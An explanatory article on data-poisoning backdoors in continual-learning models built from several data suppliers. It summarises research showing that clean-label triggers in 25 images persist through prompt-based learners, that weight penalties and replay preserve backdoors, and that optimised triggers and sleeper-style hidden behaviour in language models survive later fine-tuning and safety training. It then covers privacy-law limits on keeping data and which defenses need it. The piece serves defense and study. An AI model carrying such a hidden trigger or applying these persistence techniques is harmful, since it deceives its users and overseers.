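# Defending against backdoors when past training data cannot be kept: continual learning from several data suppliers

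## How can one of several data suppliers plant a backdoor that lasts?

Continual learning means training one machine-learning model on a sequence of tasks, normally without access to the data from earlier tasks. For example, a company might teach an image classifier new product categories every few months and buy the photographs for each category from a different firm. The company is the builder, which trains the model and has to defend it, and each firm that provides part of the data is a supplier. If privacy law or the supply contract forbids long-term storage, the builder trains on each delivery and then deletes it.

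A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained model give an answer an attacker chose in advance whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. A supplier can try to plant a backdoor by tampering with some of the samples it provides. Many defenses find or remove backdoors, but many of these need samples of past training data, which a builder who had to delete everything no longer has.

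One supplier's backdoor is a problem for the builder only if it survives training on the other suppliers' data. It might fade on its own, because neural networks quickly lose old skills when they train on new data, and a backdoor is also learned.

### Forgetting, and how builders prevent it

In the usual formal description, the builder receives tasks $D_1, \dots, D_T$ in order. Each $D_t$ is a set of labeled inputs, and by the time training on $D_t$ starts, the builder can no longer use $D_1$ to $D_{t-1}$. In *class-incremental* learning, every task brings classes that the model has never seen. ImageNet-R, an image benchmark with 200 classes, is a common test case. Researchers split it into, for example, 10 tasks of 20 classes each. After the tenth task, the model has to pick the right class out of all 200 without being told which task an image belongs to.

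Training lowers the error only on the current data. When the model learns classes 21 to 40, nothing preserves the weights it used to recognise the first 20, so they change. The result is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data.

The most direct remedy is replay. The builder stores some samples of each task in a replay buffer and mixes them into later training, so that training still penalizes mistakes on the old classes. Some versions train a second network to generate imitation samples and replay those instead. Ordinary replay works well, but it requires storing old data, which a supplier's contract may forbid.

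Other methods store no samples and instead penalise changes to important weights. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) is the standard example. When a task ends, the builder estimates a number $F_i$ for each weight $\theta_i$. The number is large if the model's error on that task reacts strongly to small changes in the weight. On the next task, the builder then minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

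where $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the weight's value at the end of the old task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights with a small $F_i$ can still move freely. Moving a weight with a large $F_i$ raises the total loss, so training mostly leaves it where it was.

Builders can also give each task its own weights. In a strict version, they train a small module, called an *expert*, for each task, then freeze it and attach it to a shared pretrained model. Later training cannot damage a frozen expert, but the system grows with every task and needs a way to choose the right expert for each new input.

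Prompt-based methods are the ones that matter most for the attack below. They start from a large pretrained image network and leave its weights alone. The network, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors. A *prompt* is a short run of extra vectors that goes into this sequence and steers the output. L2P, the first method to use prompts for continual learning, works as follows:

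1. The builder sets up a pool of prompts, each with a key vector $k_i$.
2. An image $x$ passes through the frozen network without prompts, which yields a feature vector $q(x)$.
3. The method compares $q(x)$ with every key by cosine similarity and takes the few prompts whose keys match best.
4. The image passes through the network again, this time with those prompts, and a classifier picks the class.

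Training changes only the prompts, the keys and the classifier, so learning new classes disturbs old ones less than training the whole network would, and the builder doesn't need to keep any old images. Later methods vary this design. DualPrompt adds prompts that all tasks share. CODA-Prompt uses a weighted sum of all the prompts in the pool, whereas L2P picks only a few. PGP, an add-on to L2P or DualPrompt, restricts updates to directions that interfere little with what the prompts already do.

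### How poisoned data carries a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor through training data is a *label-flip attack*. The attacker adds a trigger, perhaps a small square in the bottom corner, to some training images of dogs and trucks and changes their labels to "cat". The model learns to associate the square with the label "cat". Anyone who looks through the data can catch this, because a truck labeled "cat" is an obvious mistake.

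In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker alters the images but leaves the labels correct. For example, it adds the trigger to genuine pictures of cats. Training associates the trigger with the cat class, and if the association is strong enough, the model also classifies a truck with the trigger as a cat. This is harder to achieve because the trigger appears only on cats during training, so the association has to generalize to images of other things. It is also the natural choice for a supplier who provides a single class, since that supplier has no trucks to mislabel and a reviewer who compares its images with their labels will find nothing wrong.

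Researchers score an attack with two numbers. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. An attacker wants a high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy, so that routine testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

### Twenty-five images from one supplier

Nguyen, Tran and Ho tested this situation on six prompt-based learners in *Attack On Prompt* (2024; published at AAAI in April 2025). Each class comes from a different supplier, and one supplier is the attacker. The attacker wants the model to label every image that carries its trigger as the class it supplies, whatever the image shows, and to keep doing so however many tasks the model learns afterwards.

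The attacker has no access to the builder's model, the training procedure or the other suppliers' data, and it cannot change labels. It may alter at most 25 images, changing each pixel by no more than 16 steps on the usual 255-step scale. It has two advantages, though. When it uses the backdoor on the finished model, it applies the trigger at three times the strength used in the training data. It also prepared on a practice model with L2P's own settings and the same pretrained network as five of the six victims, although Nguyen and colleagues call the setting "black-box". A supplier who guessed the builder's network wrongly might do worse. HiDe-Prompt, the one victim with a different pretrained network, had a somewhat lower ASR on the longer sequences, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest the mismatch as a possible cause.

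The table gives their results on ImageNet-R with no defense. The attacker supplies one class in the first task. All figures are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Learner | ASR, 5 tasks | ASR, 10 tasks | ASR, 20 tasks | Clean accuracy, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.76 | 99.56 | 98.24 | 62.43 |
| L2P with PGP | 99.33 | 99.36 | 98.84 | 61.73 |
| DualPrompt | 99.57 | 99.26 | 96.17 | 69.17 |
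| DualPrompt with PGP | 99.83 | 99.17 | 97.01 | 69.24 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.65 | 94.66 | 93.79 | 71.99 |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.16 | 96.55 | 71.27 | 72.86 |

A builder who monitored only clean accuracy would not have noticed the attack. Accuracy was at most 1.04 percentage points lower than an unattacked learner's, and in a couple of cases it was slightly higher.

Some image patterns fool even a classifier trained on clean data, so an attacker who found one would not need to poison anything. To check whether their triggers worked this way, Nguyen and colleagues showed the triggered images to learners trained only on clean data. The attack success rate was 0.00% in all four cases they tried, so the effect comes from the 25 poisoned images.

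The timing of the poisoning apparently matters little. When the poisoned class arrived in the first, fourth or tenth of ten tasks, the ASR against L2P was 99.56%, 99.61% and 99.89%, respectively. Arriving late helps the attacker slightly because less training follows. Designing the attack to survive later training helps far more. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested Narcissus, an earlier clean-label attack that does not prepare for later tasks, on CUB200, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes. Subtracting the improvements they report from their own attack's scores gives Narcissus an ASR between about 10% and 58%, depending on the learner and on the public images used to prepare the attack. Their own attack scored above 99.9% in each of those cases.

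Even the hardened backdoor fades somewhat with more tasks, and all six learners have a lower ASR with 20 tasks than with five. More tasks mean more updates to the prompts and the classifier after the poisoned delivery, and each update can weaken what the model learned from it. Accuracy on the legitimate classes declines in the same way. L2P's clean accuracy, for example, falls from 64.27% with five tasks to 60.51% with 20. A builder cannot rely on this decay for protection, because for most of these learners clean accuracy falls about as much as ASR does.

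CODA-Prompt at 20 tasks is the exception, with an ASR of 71.27%, probably because it always uses a weighted mixture of its entire prompt pool. Prompts from clean data therefore still have some influence on a triggered image. In learners that select a few prompts per image, Nguyen and colleagues found that triggered images kept matching one particular prompt that clean images hardly ever used. With the other prompts left out, little remains to pull the prediction back toward the right class.

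This explanation is plausible, but nobody has isolated it in an experiment. Part of the gap may come from differences between CODA-Prompt's design and the attacker's L2P-style practice model. The resistance is also unreliable, since the same learner had an ASR of 98.16% with five tasks. Even an ASR of 71% would be a serious breach in most applications.

#### How small is 0.1%?

Nguyen and colleagues describe their 25 images as 0.1% of ImageNet-R, a share small enough to make them hard to find in the complete dataset. But a builder who receives one delivery at a time searches only that delivery, where 25 images would be a larger share.

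In their paper, 600 images make up 2.5% of the training data, so the training set has 600 / 0.025 = 24,000 images. With 200 classes, the average class, and so the average delivery, has 120 images. If 25 of those carry the trigger, the attacker has altered about a fifth of its delivery (20.8%). Nguyen and colleagues define the poisoning rate this way, as a share of the attacker's own class, but report their experiments as shares of the whole dataset. The proportion is higher for the bird photographs, where 25 images are 0.5% of the training data, which implies about 5,000 images in total and about 25 per class. Because the percentage is rounded, the real classes may be a bit larger, but the attacker must have altered most or all of its delivery.

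Fewer images can be enough, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about how few. Nguyen and colleagues write that the ASR still exceeds 90% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, which would be two or three of the 24,000 images. In their table, the ASR is 91.86% for L2P and 90.77% for L2P with PGP at five poisoned images, which they label as 0.02%. At the next lower rate in the table, the values are only 13.76% and 10.08%. The table therefore does not support the claim in the text, and five images, around 4% of an average class, is the lowest number it lists with an ASR above 90%.

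### Why a method that prevents forgetting can preserve a backdoor

There is some evidence that backdoors wear off. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (USENIX Security 2025), Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in the first of five image-recognition tasks and tracked them through the rest. Heat maps showed that the model at first classified a picture of a dog by the trigger in the corner. A few tasks later, it relied on the dog's face and classified the picture correctly again. The three attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 73% to 75% over the five tasks, with a marked decline along the way.

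Guo and colleagues then looked at what changes inside a network during continual learning. After the first task, they marked the 200 neurons that mattered most to it and 200 others chosen at random, then trained the network on four more tasks. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random neurons. Different tasks also relied on largely different neurons, with at most 6.4% overlap between any two tasks. So whatever is stored in the important neurons of an early task tends to stay there.

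Their two attacks exploit this stability. In the "blind" version, the attacker slips altered code into the builder's training software, and the code plants and maintains the backdoor during every task without the attacker seeing the data. In the "latent" version, the attacker controls the training of one task and ties the backdoor to neurons that later tasks will not change. The attacker does not tamper with the other tasks. The blind attack averaged 92% and the latent attack 90% in the comparison where ordinary backdoors averaged about 74%. Guo and colleagues also ran the latent attack against six continual-learning methods on three datasets with two network designs, and the lowest ASR among these 36 combinations was 82%. The attack worked on text too, averaging 93.4% over ten newsgroup classification tasks.

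A supplier who sends only data can carry out neither of these attacks, because both require interfering with the builder's code or the training itself. Both also change labels. They become relevant when a supplier delivers a trained component, or when the builder uses training code from a public repository without checking it. For the data-only case, they are useful as evidence of where lasting backdoors are located.

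Pham, Ta and colleagues isolated the effect of a weight penalty more cleanly in their 2024 paper, *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They started with an image classifier whose backdoor worked every time and trained it further on clean images. Plain training at a fairly high learning rate, meaning large steps in each update, reduced the ASR to 7.07%. When they added the EWC penalty and kept the data and learning rate the same, the ASR stayed at 82.09%. Clean accuracy was also lower with the penalty, at 85.32% compared with 89.76% without it.

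The penalty can preserve a backdoor because the builder estimates the importance $F_i$ from the old task's data. If some of that data carries a trigger, the weights that link the trigger to the target class also count as important, and the penalty protects them just as it protects the weights for skills the builder wants. Replay can also preserve a backdoor if poisoned samples end up in the buffer, because every replay teaches the backdoor again. Salish and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, name replay buffers, incremental updates and the reuse of learned features as ways to plant lasting backdoors in connected devices and industrial control systems.

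The result of Pham and colleagues has limited generality. Their attacker controlled the entire initial training and prepared the model so that the backdoor would be hard to remove. At lower learning rates, the backdoor survived at 100% with or without the penalty. Large updates erase backdoors, and continual-learning methods are designed to prevent large updates to anything important.

Prompt-based learning appeals to builders who cannot store data because it retains what it has learned without a buffer of old samples. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, it also retained a backdoor planted with 25 images from one supplier through 19 further tasks. The only defense that removed the backdoor required stored samples from all tasks, which these builders do not have.

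### Language models and bought-in data

Companies also fine-tune language models repeatedly for new domains or new kinds of request, often on outside data, which amounts to continual learning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Anthropic that a model trained to behave normally until a certain phrase appeared in its input kept its hidden behaviour through a range of safety training methods. If training aimed at good behaviour does not remove a backdoor, there is little reason to rely on routine updates to do so.

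Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning depends a great deal on its trigger. They planted a backdoor in three small language models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, for the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. When a prompt ended with the trigger, the models refused to answer. Then, as an unsuspecting user might, they fine-tuned the models on clean data for the same task, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean data from the original task.

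A simple trigger made of rare words mostly stopped working. Its attack success rate (ASR) in LLaMA3.2-1B fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it started at only 46% and fell to zero. It remained a threat after the first round only in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its ASR was 70%. But Cui and colleagues also optimised a trigger to outlast later training, and its ASR was 99% or 100% in all three models after both rounds. This matches the pattern in image models, where hardened backdoors persist after careless ones fade.

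Replay hurt the defender by preserving the backdoor, even though the replayed data was entirely clean. When Cui and colleagues left the original task out of the second round for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the optimised backdoor's ASR fell to 67% and accuracy on the task fell to about 81%. When they replayed data from the task, accuracy recovered to about 88%, but the ASR was 100%. The optimised trigger moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as the original task does, so training on the task also reinforces the backdoor. Freezing part of the model had the same effect on the ASR and ruined the model's ability to learn programming.

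Clean replay may not protect backdoors in general. The simple triggers faded in the two larger models even though Cui and colleagues replayed the same kind of data there. Their attacker was also in a stronger position than a data supplier, because it held the model before release and could tune the trigger on it. Finally, the models were tiny by current standards, so the results may differ at the size companies deploy.

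Poisoned third-party datasets are a concern in practice as well as in the laboratory. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can hijack coding agents, systems that write and run software for a user. The consequences include remote code execution, where the attacker's commands run on the victim's machine, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier produces a wrong label.

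## What do privacy rules and data contracts stop the builder from keeping?

Continual learning researchers commonly assume that the builder cannot store past data, usually citing privacy. European and US privacy rules only partly support this assumption. They limit how long a company may hold data about people and what it may use the data for, but they contain no general ban on keeping training data. They also don't apply to data unrelated to people. A company that buys photographs of products can keep them for as long as its supply contracts allow, while a company that trains on medical scans has far less freedom.

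### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, covers personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Three principles in its Article 5 bear on stored training data:

- *Purpose limitation*: a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not use it later in ways that are incompatible with them.
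- *Data minimisation*: the company may process only the data that the purpose requires.
- *Storage limitation*: the company may keep the data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *Principles of Data Protection* that companies should process personal data only if they could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should keep the storage period to a strict minimum.

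If the stated purpose is "training a model", the reason for holding the data ends when training ends. That is the legal basis for the assumption in machine-learning papers that past data cannot be kept. But the builder chooses the purpose, and could include testing the model for tampering. It would have to decide this by the time it obtains the data, because companies must tell people the purpose at that point, as the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains.

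The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, gives this approach some support. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that a company may process personal data to avoid bias and errors in a model if the stated purpose clearly includes this and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. A backdoor is arguably an error of this kind, although the passage doesn't mention tampering.

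The GDPR also allows longer storage for scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest, with safeguards. *Data Protection Principles*, from Malta's regulator, the IDPC, sets out those safeguards. A university hospital might qualify, but a company would find it harder to argue that protecting a commercial product is research.

People can also demand deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a company to erase someone's data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs the data for the original purpose, or if the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains. One exception covers data that the company needs to pursue or defend a legal claim. A builder that has already found poisoned records could probably use this exception to keep them as evidence, but it is a much weaker reason to keep everything in case a backdoor turns up later.

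### US health data and supply contracts

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, has a more explicit deletion rule. A hospital that gives patient data to a contractor must have a written contract with that contractor. When the contract ends, the contractor must return or destroy all the patient data it still holds in any form, if feasible, and keep no copies. If this isn't feasible, the contract's protections continue, and the contractor may use the data only for the purposes that made return or destruction infeasible.

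A builder could hardly rely on the words "if feasible" to keep scans for later backdoor checks, since a folder of scans is easy to delete. But the rule takes effect only when the contract ends. If the contract runs for as long as the hospital uses the model, and security testing is part of the service, the builder may not have to delete the scans for years.

Hospitals can also remove names and other direct identifiers and share the rest as a "limited data set" for research, public health or health care operations. This requires a data-use agreement, which must state who may use the data and for what, require safeguards, and forbid the recipient from identifying or contacting the patients. HIPAA doesn't require the recipient to delete the data when the agreement ends, but hospitals commonly add a clause requiring the recipient to return or destroy it. Fully de-identified data falls outside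 HIPAA, so only the contract limits how long the builder can keep it.

Contracts can be stricter than privacy law. A firm that sells photographs may license them for a single training run so it can charge again for the next one. The builder's security needs don't override that limit, so the builder has to negotiate for longer storage before signing.

### The duty to resist poisoning

These rules push the builder to delete data, and the EU's AI Act will soon require some builders to defend against poisoned data. Its Article 15 covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. The summary at the top of the European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning among the attacks these systems need measures against. The legal text, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, is more flexible. It requires measures to prevent, detect and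 respond to data poisoning "where appropriate", suited to the circumstances and the risks. The article also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after release, but it concerns feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the AI omnibus, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit assessment, must now comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028, and the National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

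A system already on the market on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It isn't clear whether a yearly training round on a new supplier's data counts as a significant change. A builder that planned and documented the updates from the start could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

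The omnibus could also reduce what Article 15 requires for medical devices. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Systems covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, can meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions in that law. So exactly what someone who builds a scan-reading system must do is still unsettled.

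### Can security justify keeping the data?

The duties to delete data and to resist poisoning conflict less than they seem to, because Article 15 does not require anyone to store training data. A builder can inspect each delivery while it legally holds the data, then delete it. But the builder then cannot go back to the data if a problem appears later.

The AI Act gives the builder no general permission to avoid that loss. The European Union left the GDPR in force alongside it, with exceptions in only two articles. One of them, Article 4a, allows companies to process sensitive personal data, including health data, to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The company must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also restrict access, not pass the data on, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The AI Act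 has no equivalent for poisoning. Under those conditions, a builder could use patients' health data to check whether its model misses more tumours in women than in men, but it couldn't rely on the same article to look for a backdoor.

For personal data that isn't sensitive, the builder can try to rely on *legitimate interest*, one of the GDPR's general grounds for processing data without consent. The EDPB describes a test with three steps:

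1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest.
2. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

The first step, showing a legitimate interest, should be easy, since the EDPB gives better threat detection in an information system as an example. The second, showing that the builder needs to keep the data, depends on technical evidence. The only defense that removed the backdoor of Nguyen and colleagues needed stored samples, which supports keeping data. If a defense that stores no records works equally well, the builder can no longer argue that keeping them is necessary. At the third step, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect. Someone who uploads a photograph to a shop's website may not expect another company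 to hold it for years as a precaution. People also have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers the quality and safety of medical devices, but only if EU or national law provides a basis for the processing. Article 15 of the AI Act looks like a weak basis, because it leaves the choice of measures open and some of them require no stored data.

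The GDPR sets no fixed number of years for any of this. A storage period is easier to defend if it ends with a specific event, such as the completion of checks on a delivery and on the model trained from it. Article 4a takes a similar approach. But a bias check produces a measurable result, whereas no test can show that a model has no backdoor. A builder could therefore always claim that it needs the data a little longer, and a regulator is unlikely to keep accepting that claim for as long as the model is in use.

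### Would the pending GDPR amendments help?

The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed a position on changes to data protection and privacy rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The changes are not yet law. Negotiations with the European Parliament start only when the Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

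The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that a proposed Article 25a would clarify when pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, is personal. The same records might be personal data for the hospital that holds the key to the codes, but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. If the builder were such a recipient, the GDPR would not apply to the coded scans it kept, and only the contract would require deletion. The proposal reflects an existing ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, so a builder may already be able to make this argument. The argument would not work for a builder that processes the scans on the hospital's behalf, because that builder would not count as an independent recipient.

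Another proposal would make it easier to use personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* cites the privacy campaign group noyb, which argues that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies using or training AI have an overriding legitimate interest. noyb also says the member states want to narrow the definition of personal data, whereas Lewis Silkin and The Brussels Times report that the definition stays the same. All three may be describing the same change, because Article 25a could put coded data outside the law's scope for some companies without altering the definition.

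If these amendments pass, builders will find it easier to justify training on personal data and perhaps checking it for tampering. But being allowed to use the data would not entitle builders to keep it indefinitely, and the amendments would not cancel a deletion clause in a supply contract.

### When is the trained model itself personal data?

Deleting the training data doesn't necessarily end the builder's obligations. Training can leave information about individuals in a model's weights, and attackers can sometimes extract it. The EDPB therefore holds that a trained model is not always anonymous. For example, a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice is clearly not anonymous. For models without such a purpose, regulators have to decide case by case.

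The EDPB considers a model anonymous if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the builder or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so a model that only employees can access may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

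The builder has to provide the evidence. It can cite steps it took during training, such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change the result. It can also report tests in which it attacked its own model, such as trying to find out whether a certain person's record was in the training data. The EDPB cautions that passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to that attack. If the documentation is inadequate, a regulator may conclude that the builder has failed to meet its GDPR obligations.

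If a model is not anonymous, the GDPR applies to it, including its storage limits and right to erasure. A builder may then have to remove one person's or one supplier's contribution from the weights, which is much harder than deleting a file. The EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer used personal data unlawfully, so a builder who trained on scans it should have deleted may have trouble selling the model.

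In continual learning, the model changes with every delivery of data. Even if last year's version was assessed as anonymous, that assessment doesn't cover this year's version, which was trained on new people's data. The builder would have to repeat the tests after each update and be able to justify keeping any old versions it saves.

### Four levels of data retention

The laws and contracts lead to four typical situations, which differ in how much of a supplier's data the builder may keep after training on it. These are the retention levels in the table.

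| Retention level | What remains after training | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | The trained model, with no records or summaries | The contract requires the builder to destroy the data and everything derived from it except the model |
| Summaries | The model and condensed information about the data, such as a class prototype, the average feature vector of a class | The builder may not keep records but may keep information that identifies nobody |
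| Supplier copy | The model at the builder, and the records at the supplier, which runs checks on request | The supplier may store the records for its own purposes but may not leave them with others |
| Limited builder copy | The model and the records, until a fixed date or a deletion request | The builder has a legal ground, a stated purpose and the supplier's consent |

Different suppliers can impose different levels of restriction on the same builder. A single supplier who insists on "model only" rules out any defense that needs samples from every task.

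### Three hospitals in three years

Suppose a builder sells a system that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and "needs review". Hospital A delivers scans in spring 2027, hospital B in spring 2028 and hospital C in spring 2029, and the builder updates the model after each delivery. Someone at hospital A carries out a clean-label attack by adding a faint pattern to a few dozen healthy scans, and the model learns to classify any scan with the pattern as normal. In autumn 2029, a radiologist notices that the system has classified several scans with obvious tumours as normal, and that these scans all have the same odd pattern.

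The system was on the market before the AI Act's duties for medical devices started in August 2028. The builder has to deal with the backdoor in any case, but whether it had a legal duty to resist this attack may depend on whether the 2029 update was a significant change to the design.

If the builder may keep only the model, it has none of the hospitals' old scans. It can still confirm that the backdoor exists by copying the pattern onto new scans, if a hospital lets it use some. If it saved the 2027 version of the model, it can run the same test on that version. Only hospital A had contributed by then, so a positive result would point to A or to the pretrained network the builder started from. But the builder cannot find the poisoned scans or retrain on the old data without them. The builder is also lucky that the radiologist has already found the trigger. Otherwise, it would have to search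 for an unknown pattern.

A builder that keeps summaries still has the average feature vector of hospital A's normal scans. This average probably won't reveal the attack, because if 25 of 5,000 normal scans carry the pattern, they make up only 0.5% of it. It may be more useful for preserving the model's ordinary accuracy during a repair. It could also leak information about patients, especially if it covers only a few of them, so the builder can't assume it contains no personal data.

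If the hospitals keep the records, the builder can ask hospital A to search its 2027 delivery for the pattern. Hospitals normally store scans for years as part of patients' medical records, so the request is realistic. However, the archived files may differ from the ones the builder received. If the attacker altered only the exported copies, the originals are clean and the search finds nothing, so the contract should require the hospital to save the delivery itself. The hospital also has a conflict of interest, because it would be investigating an attack that took place there. A dishonest employee could replace the poisoned files before the search. If the contract allows it, the builder can detect this by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

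The EU's AI Act may not help the builder obtain this cooperation. Article 25 of the Act, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and third parties that supply AI models, tools, services, components or processes for it to agree in writing on information and technical access. The list does not name datasets, so it may not cover a hospital that supplies only scans. A builder that wants hospitals to answer checks should require this in the supply contract.

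Keeping a limited copy gives the builder the most options, but only while the copy exists. If each contract allows two years of storage from delivery, the builder deletes hospital A's scans in spring 2029, a few months before the radiologist's discovery. It can still use the scans from B and C to repair the model, but it no longer has the evidence in A's scans. The contracts could instead allow storage until a year after the latest update. Hospital A's scans would then still be available in autumn 2029, but the builder would have to justify holding them for three years, and every further update would extend the period.

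Deletion requests cause a similar problem. If one of hospital A's patients asks for erasure in 2028, the hospital passes on the code for that patient's scan and the builder deletes it. A few such requests make little difference to a backdoor check. A clause that allows a hospital to recall its whole delivery at any time is more dangerous, because whoever planted the backdoor could use it to destroy the evidence. The builder can negotiate a notice period long enough to finish its checks before a recall takes effect, but no contract with the hospital can suspend a patient's right to erasure.

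## Which backdoor defenses need past data, and does keeping it help?

A builder that keeps a copy of each delivery of training data can run defenses that are unavailable to a builder with only the trained model. Negotiating for that copy is worthwhile only if those defenses work against a backdoor designed for continual learning and the stored data is clean.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four standard defenses against their own 25-image backdoor. Three failed, and the fourth removed the backdoor completely but made the model clearly less accurate.

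### What each defense needs

The most demanding defenses need the whole training set. *Poison forensics* starts from an incident, such as a scan with an obvious tumour that the model labeled normal. The investigator groups the training samples by their effect on the model's weights and estimates, for each group, whether the model would have made the same mistake without it. If so, the group is probably not poisoned. The investigator splits the remaining groups and repeats the test until only a small set of suspect samples remains. If the builder has already deleted the poisoned delivery, this search can rule out the other suppliers but cannot find the poisoned samples.

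Retraining is simpler and needs just as much data. The builder throws out the suspect samples and trains a new model on the rest. The new model can't recognise any class whose images are gone.

Most other defenses need only a *clean reference set*, a small set of samples that the builder believes are unpoisoned. The table lists the common defenses.

| Defense | What it does | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
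| Poison forensics | Traces a known mistake back to the training samples that caused it | The whole training set |
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the suspect samples | The whole training set |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on clean samples | Clean samples from every task |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that stay inactive on clean samples, then fine-tunes | Clean samples from every task |
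| I-BAU | Searches for image changes that mislead the model, then trains it to resist them | Clean samples from every task |
| Feature shift tuning | Replaces the classifier and trains the new one to differ from the old one | Clean samples from every task |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that moves all images into one class | Clean samples from a range of classes |
| STRIP | Blends a suspicious input with clean images and watches the predictions | Clean samples from a range of classes |

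A reference set can be a few percent of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues report that the original work on feature shift tuning used 2% and 5%. In their own tests, they stored 600 or 1,200 of roughly 24,000 images (2.5% or 5%). With 200 classes, 1,200 images is only six per class.

### Why the newest delivery isn't enough

A builder without stored data still has the delivery it is training on. If its supplier is honest, this delivery is a clean reference set, but it covers only the newest classes. After the tenth task on ImageNet-R, for example, it contains 20 of the 200 classes.

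That is too few for any method that changes the model. Fine-tuning on the newest 20 classes is ordinary training on new data, so it causes catastrophic forgetting of the other 180. Fine-Pruning has a similar problem. A neuron that recognises only an old class stays inactive on images of new ones, as does a neuron that responds only to a trigger, so pruning would remove both. I-BAU limits the damage to accuracy by checking it on the reference set, so it can't detect damage to classes missing from that set.

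Feature shift tuning suffers most, because it discards the part of the model that assigns classes. The new classifier cannot learn a class without images of it.

The builder could keep the old classifier weights for classes without stored images and replace only the others, but this would give an attacker a reason to demand a strict deletion clause. If the attacker's class has no stored images, the builder keeps the weights that connect the trigger to that class. No one seems to have tested this, but it follows from how the method works, and it is a risk for a builder that negotiates different terms with each supplier.

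Neural Cleanse and STRIP depend less on full coverage because they examine the model without altering it. A backdoor like Nguyen and colleagues' works on images of every class, so images from the newest delivery could in principle reveal it. However, STRIP needs a threshold for what counts as a normal prediction, and one based on 20 classes might not suit the other 180.

### Four defenses against the 25-image backdoor

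Nguyen and colleagues tested the defenses on the L2P learner after it had learned ImageNet-R in ten tasks. They also tested the two detection methods at earlier stages. Before any defense was applied, the learner had a clean accuracy of 62.43% and an attack success rate of 99.56%. The AAAI version of their paper reports the same two figures and leaves the defense tests to the supplementary material.

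#### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Neural Cleanse relies on the fact that a trigger is a shortcut. To turn an arbitrary image into a convincing cat, one normally has to change a lot of it. If the model has a backdoor for "cat", a small change is enough. The method works in three steps:

1. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model put all the reference images into that class.
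2. It measures the size of each pattern.
3. It calculates an anomaly index, which shows how far the smallest patterns lie from the typical size. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

Nguyen and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to the model after tasks 1, 5 and 10, and the index never reached the threshold, probably because of the trigger's shape. Neural Cleanse was designed for compact patterns, such as a square in a corner. This trigger slightly changes pixels across the whole image, so it isn't unusually small by the method's measure.

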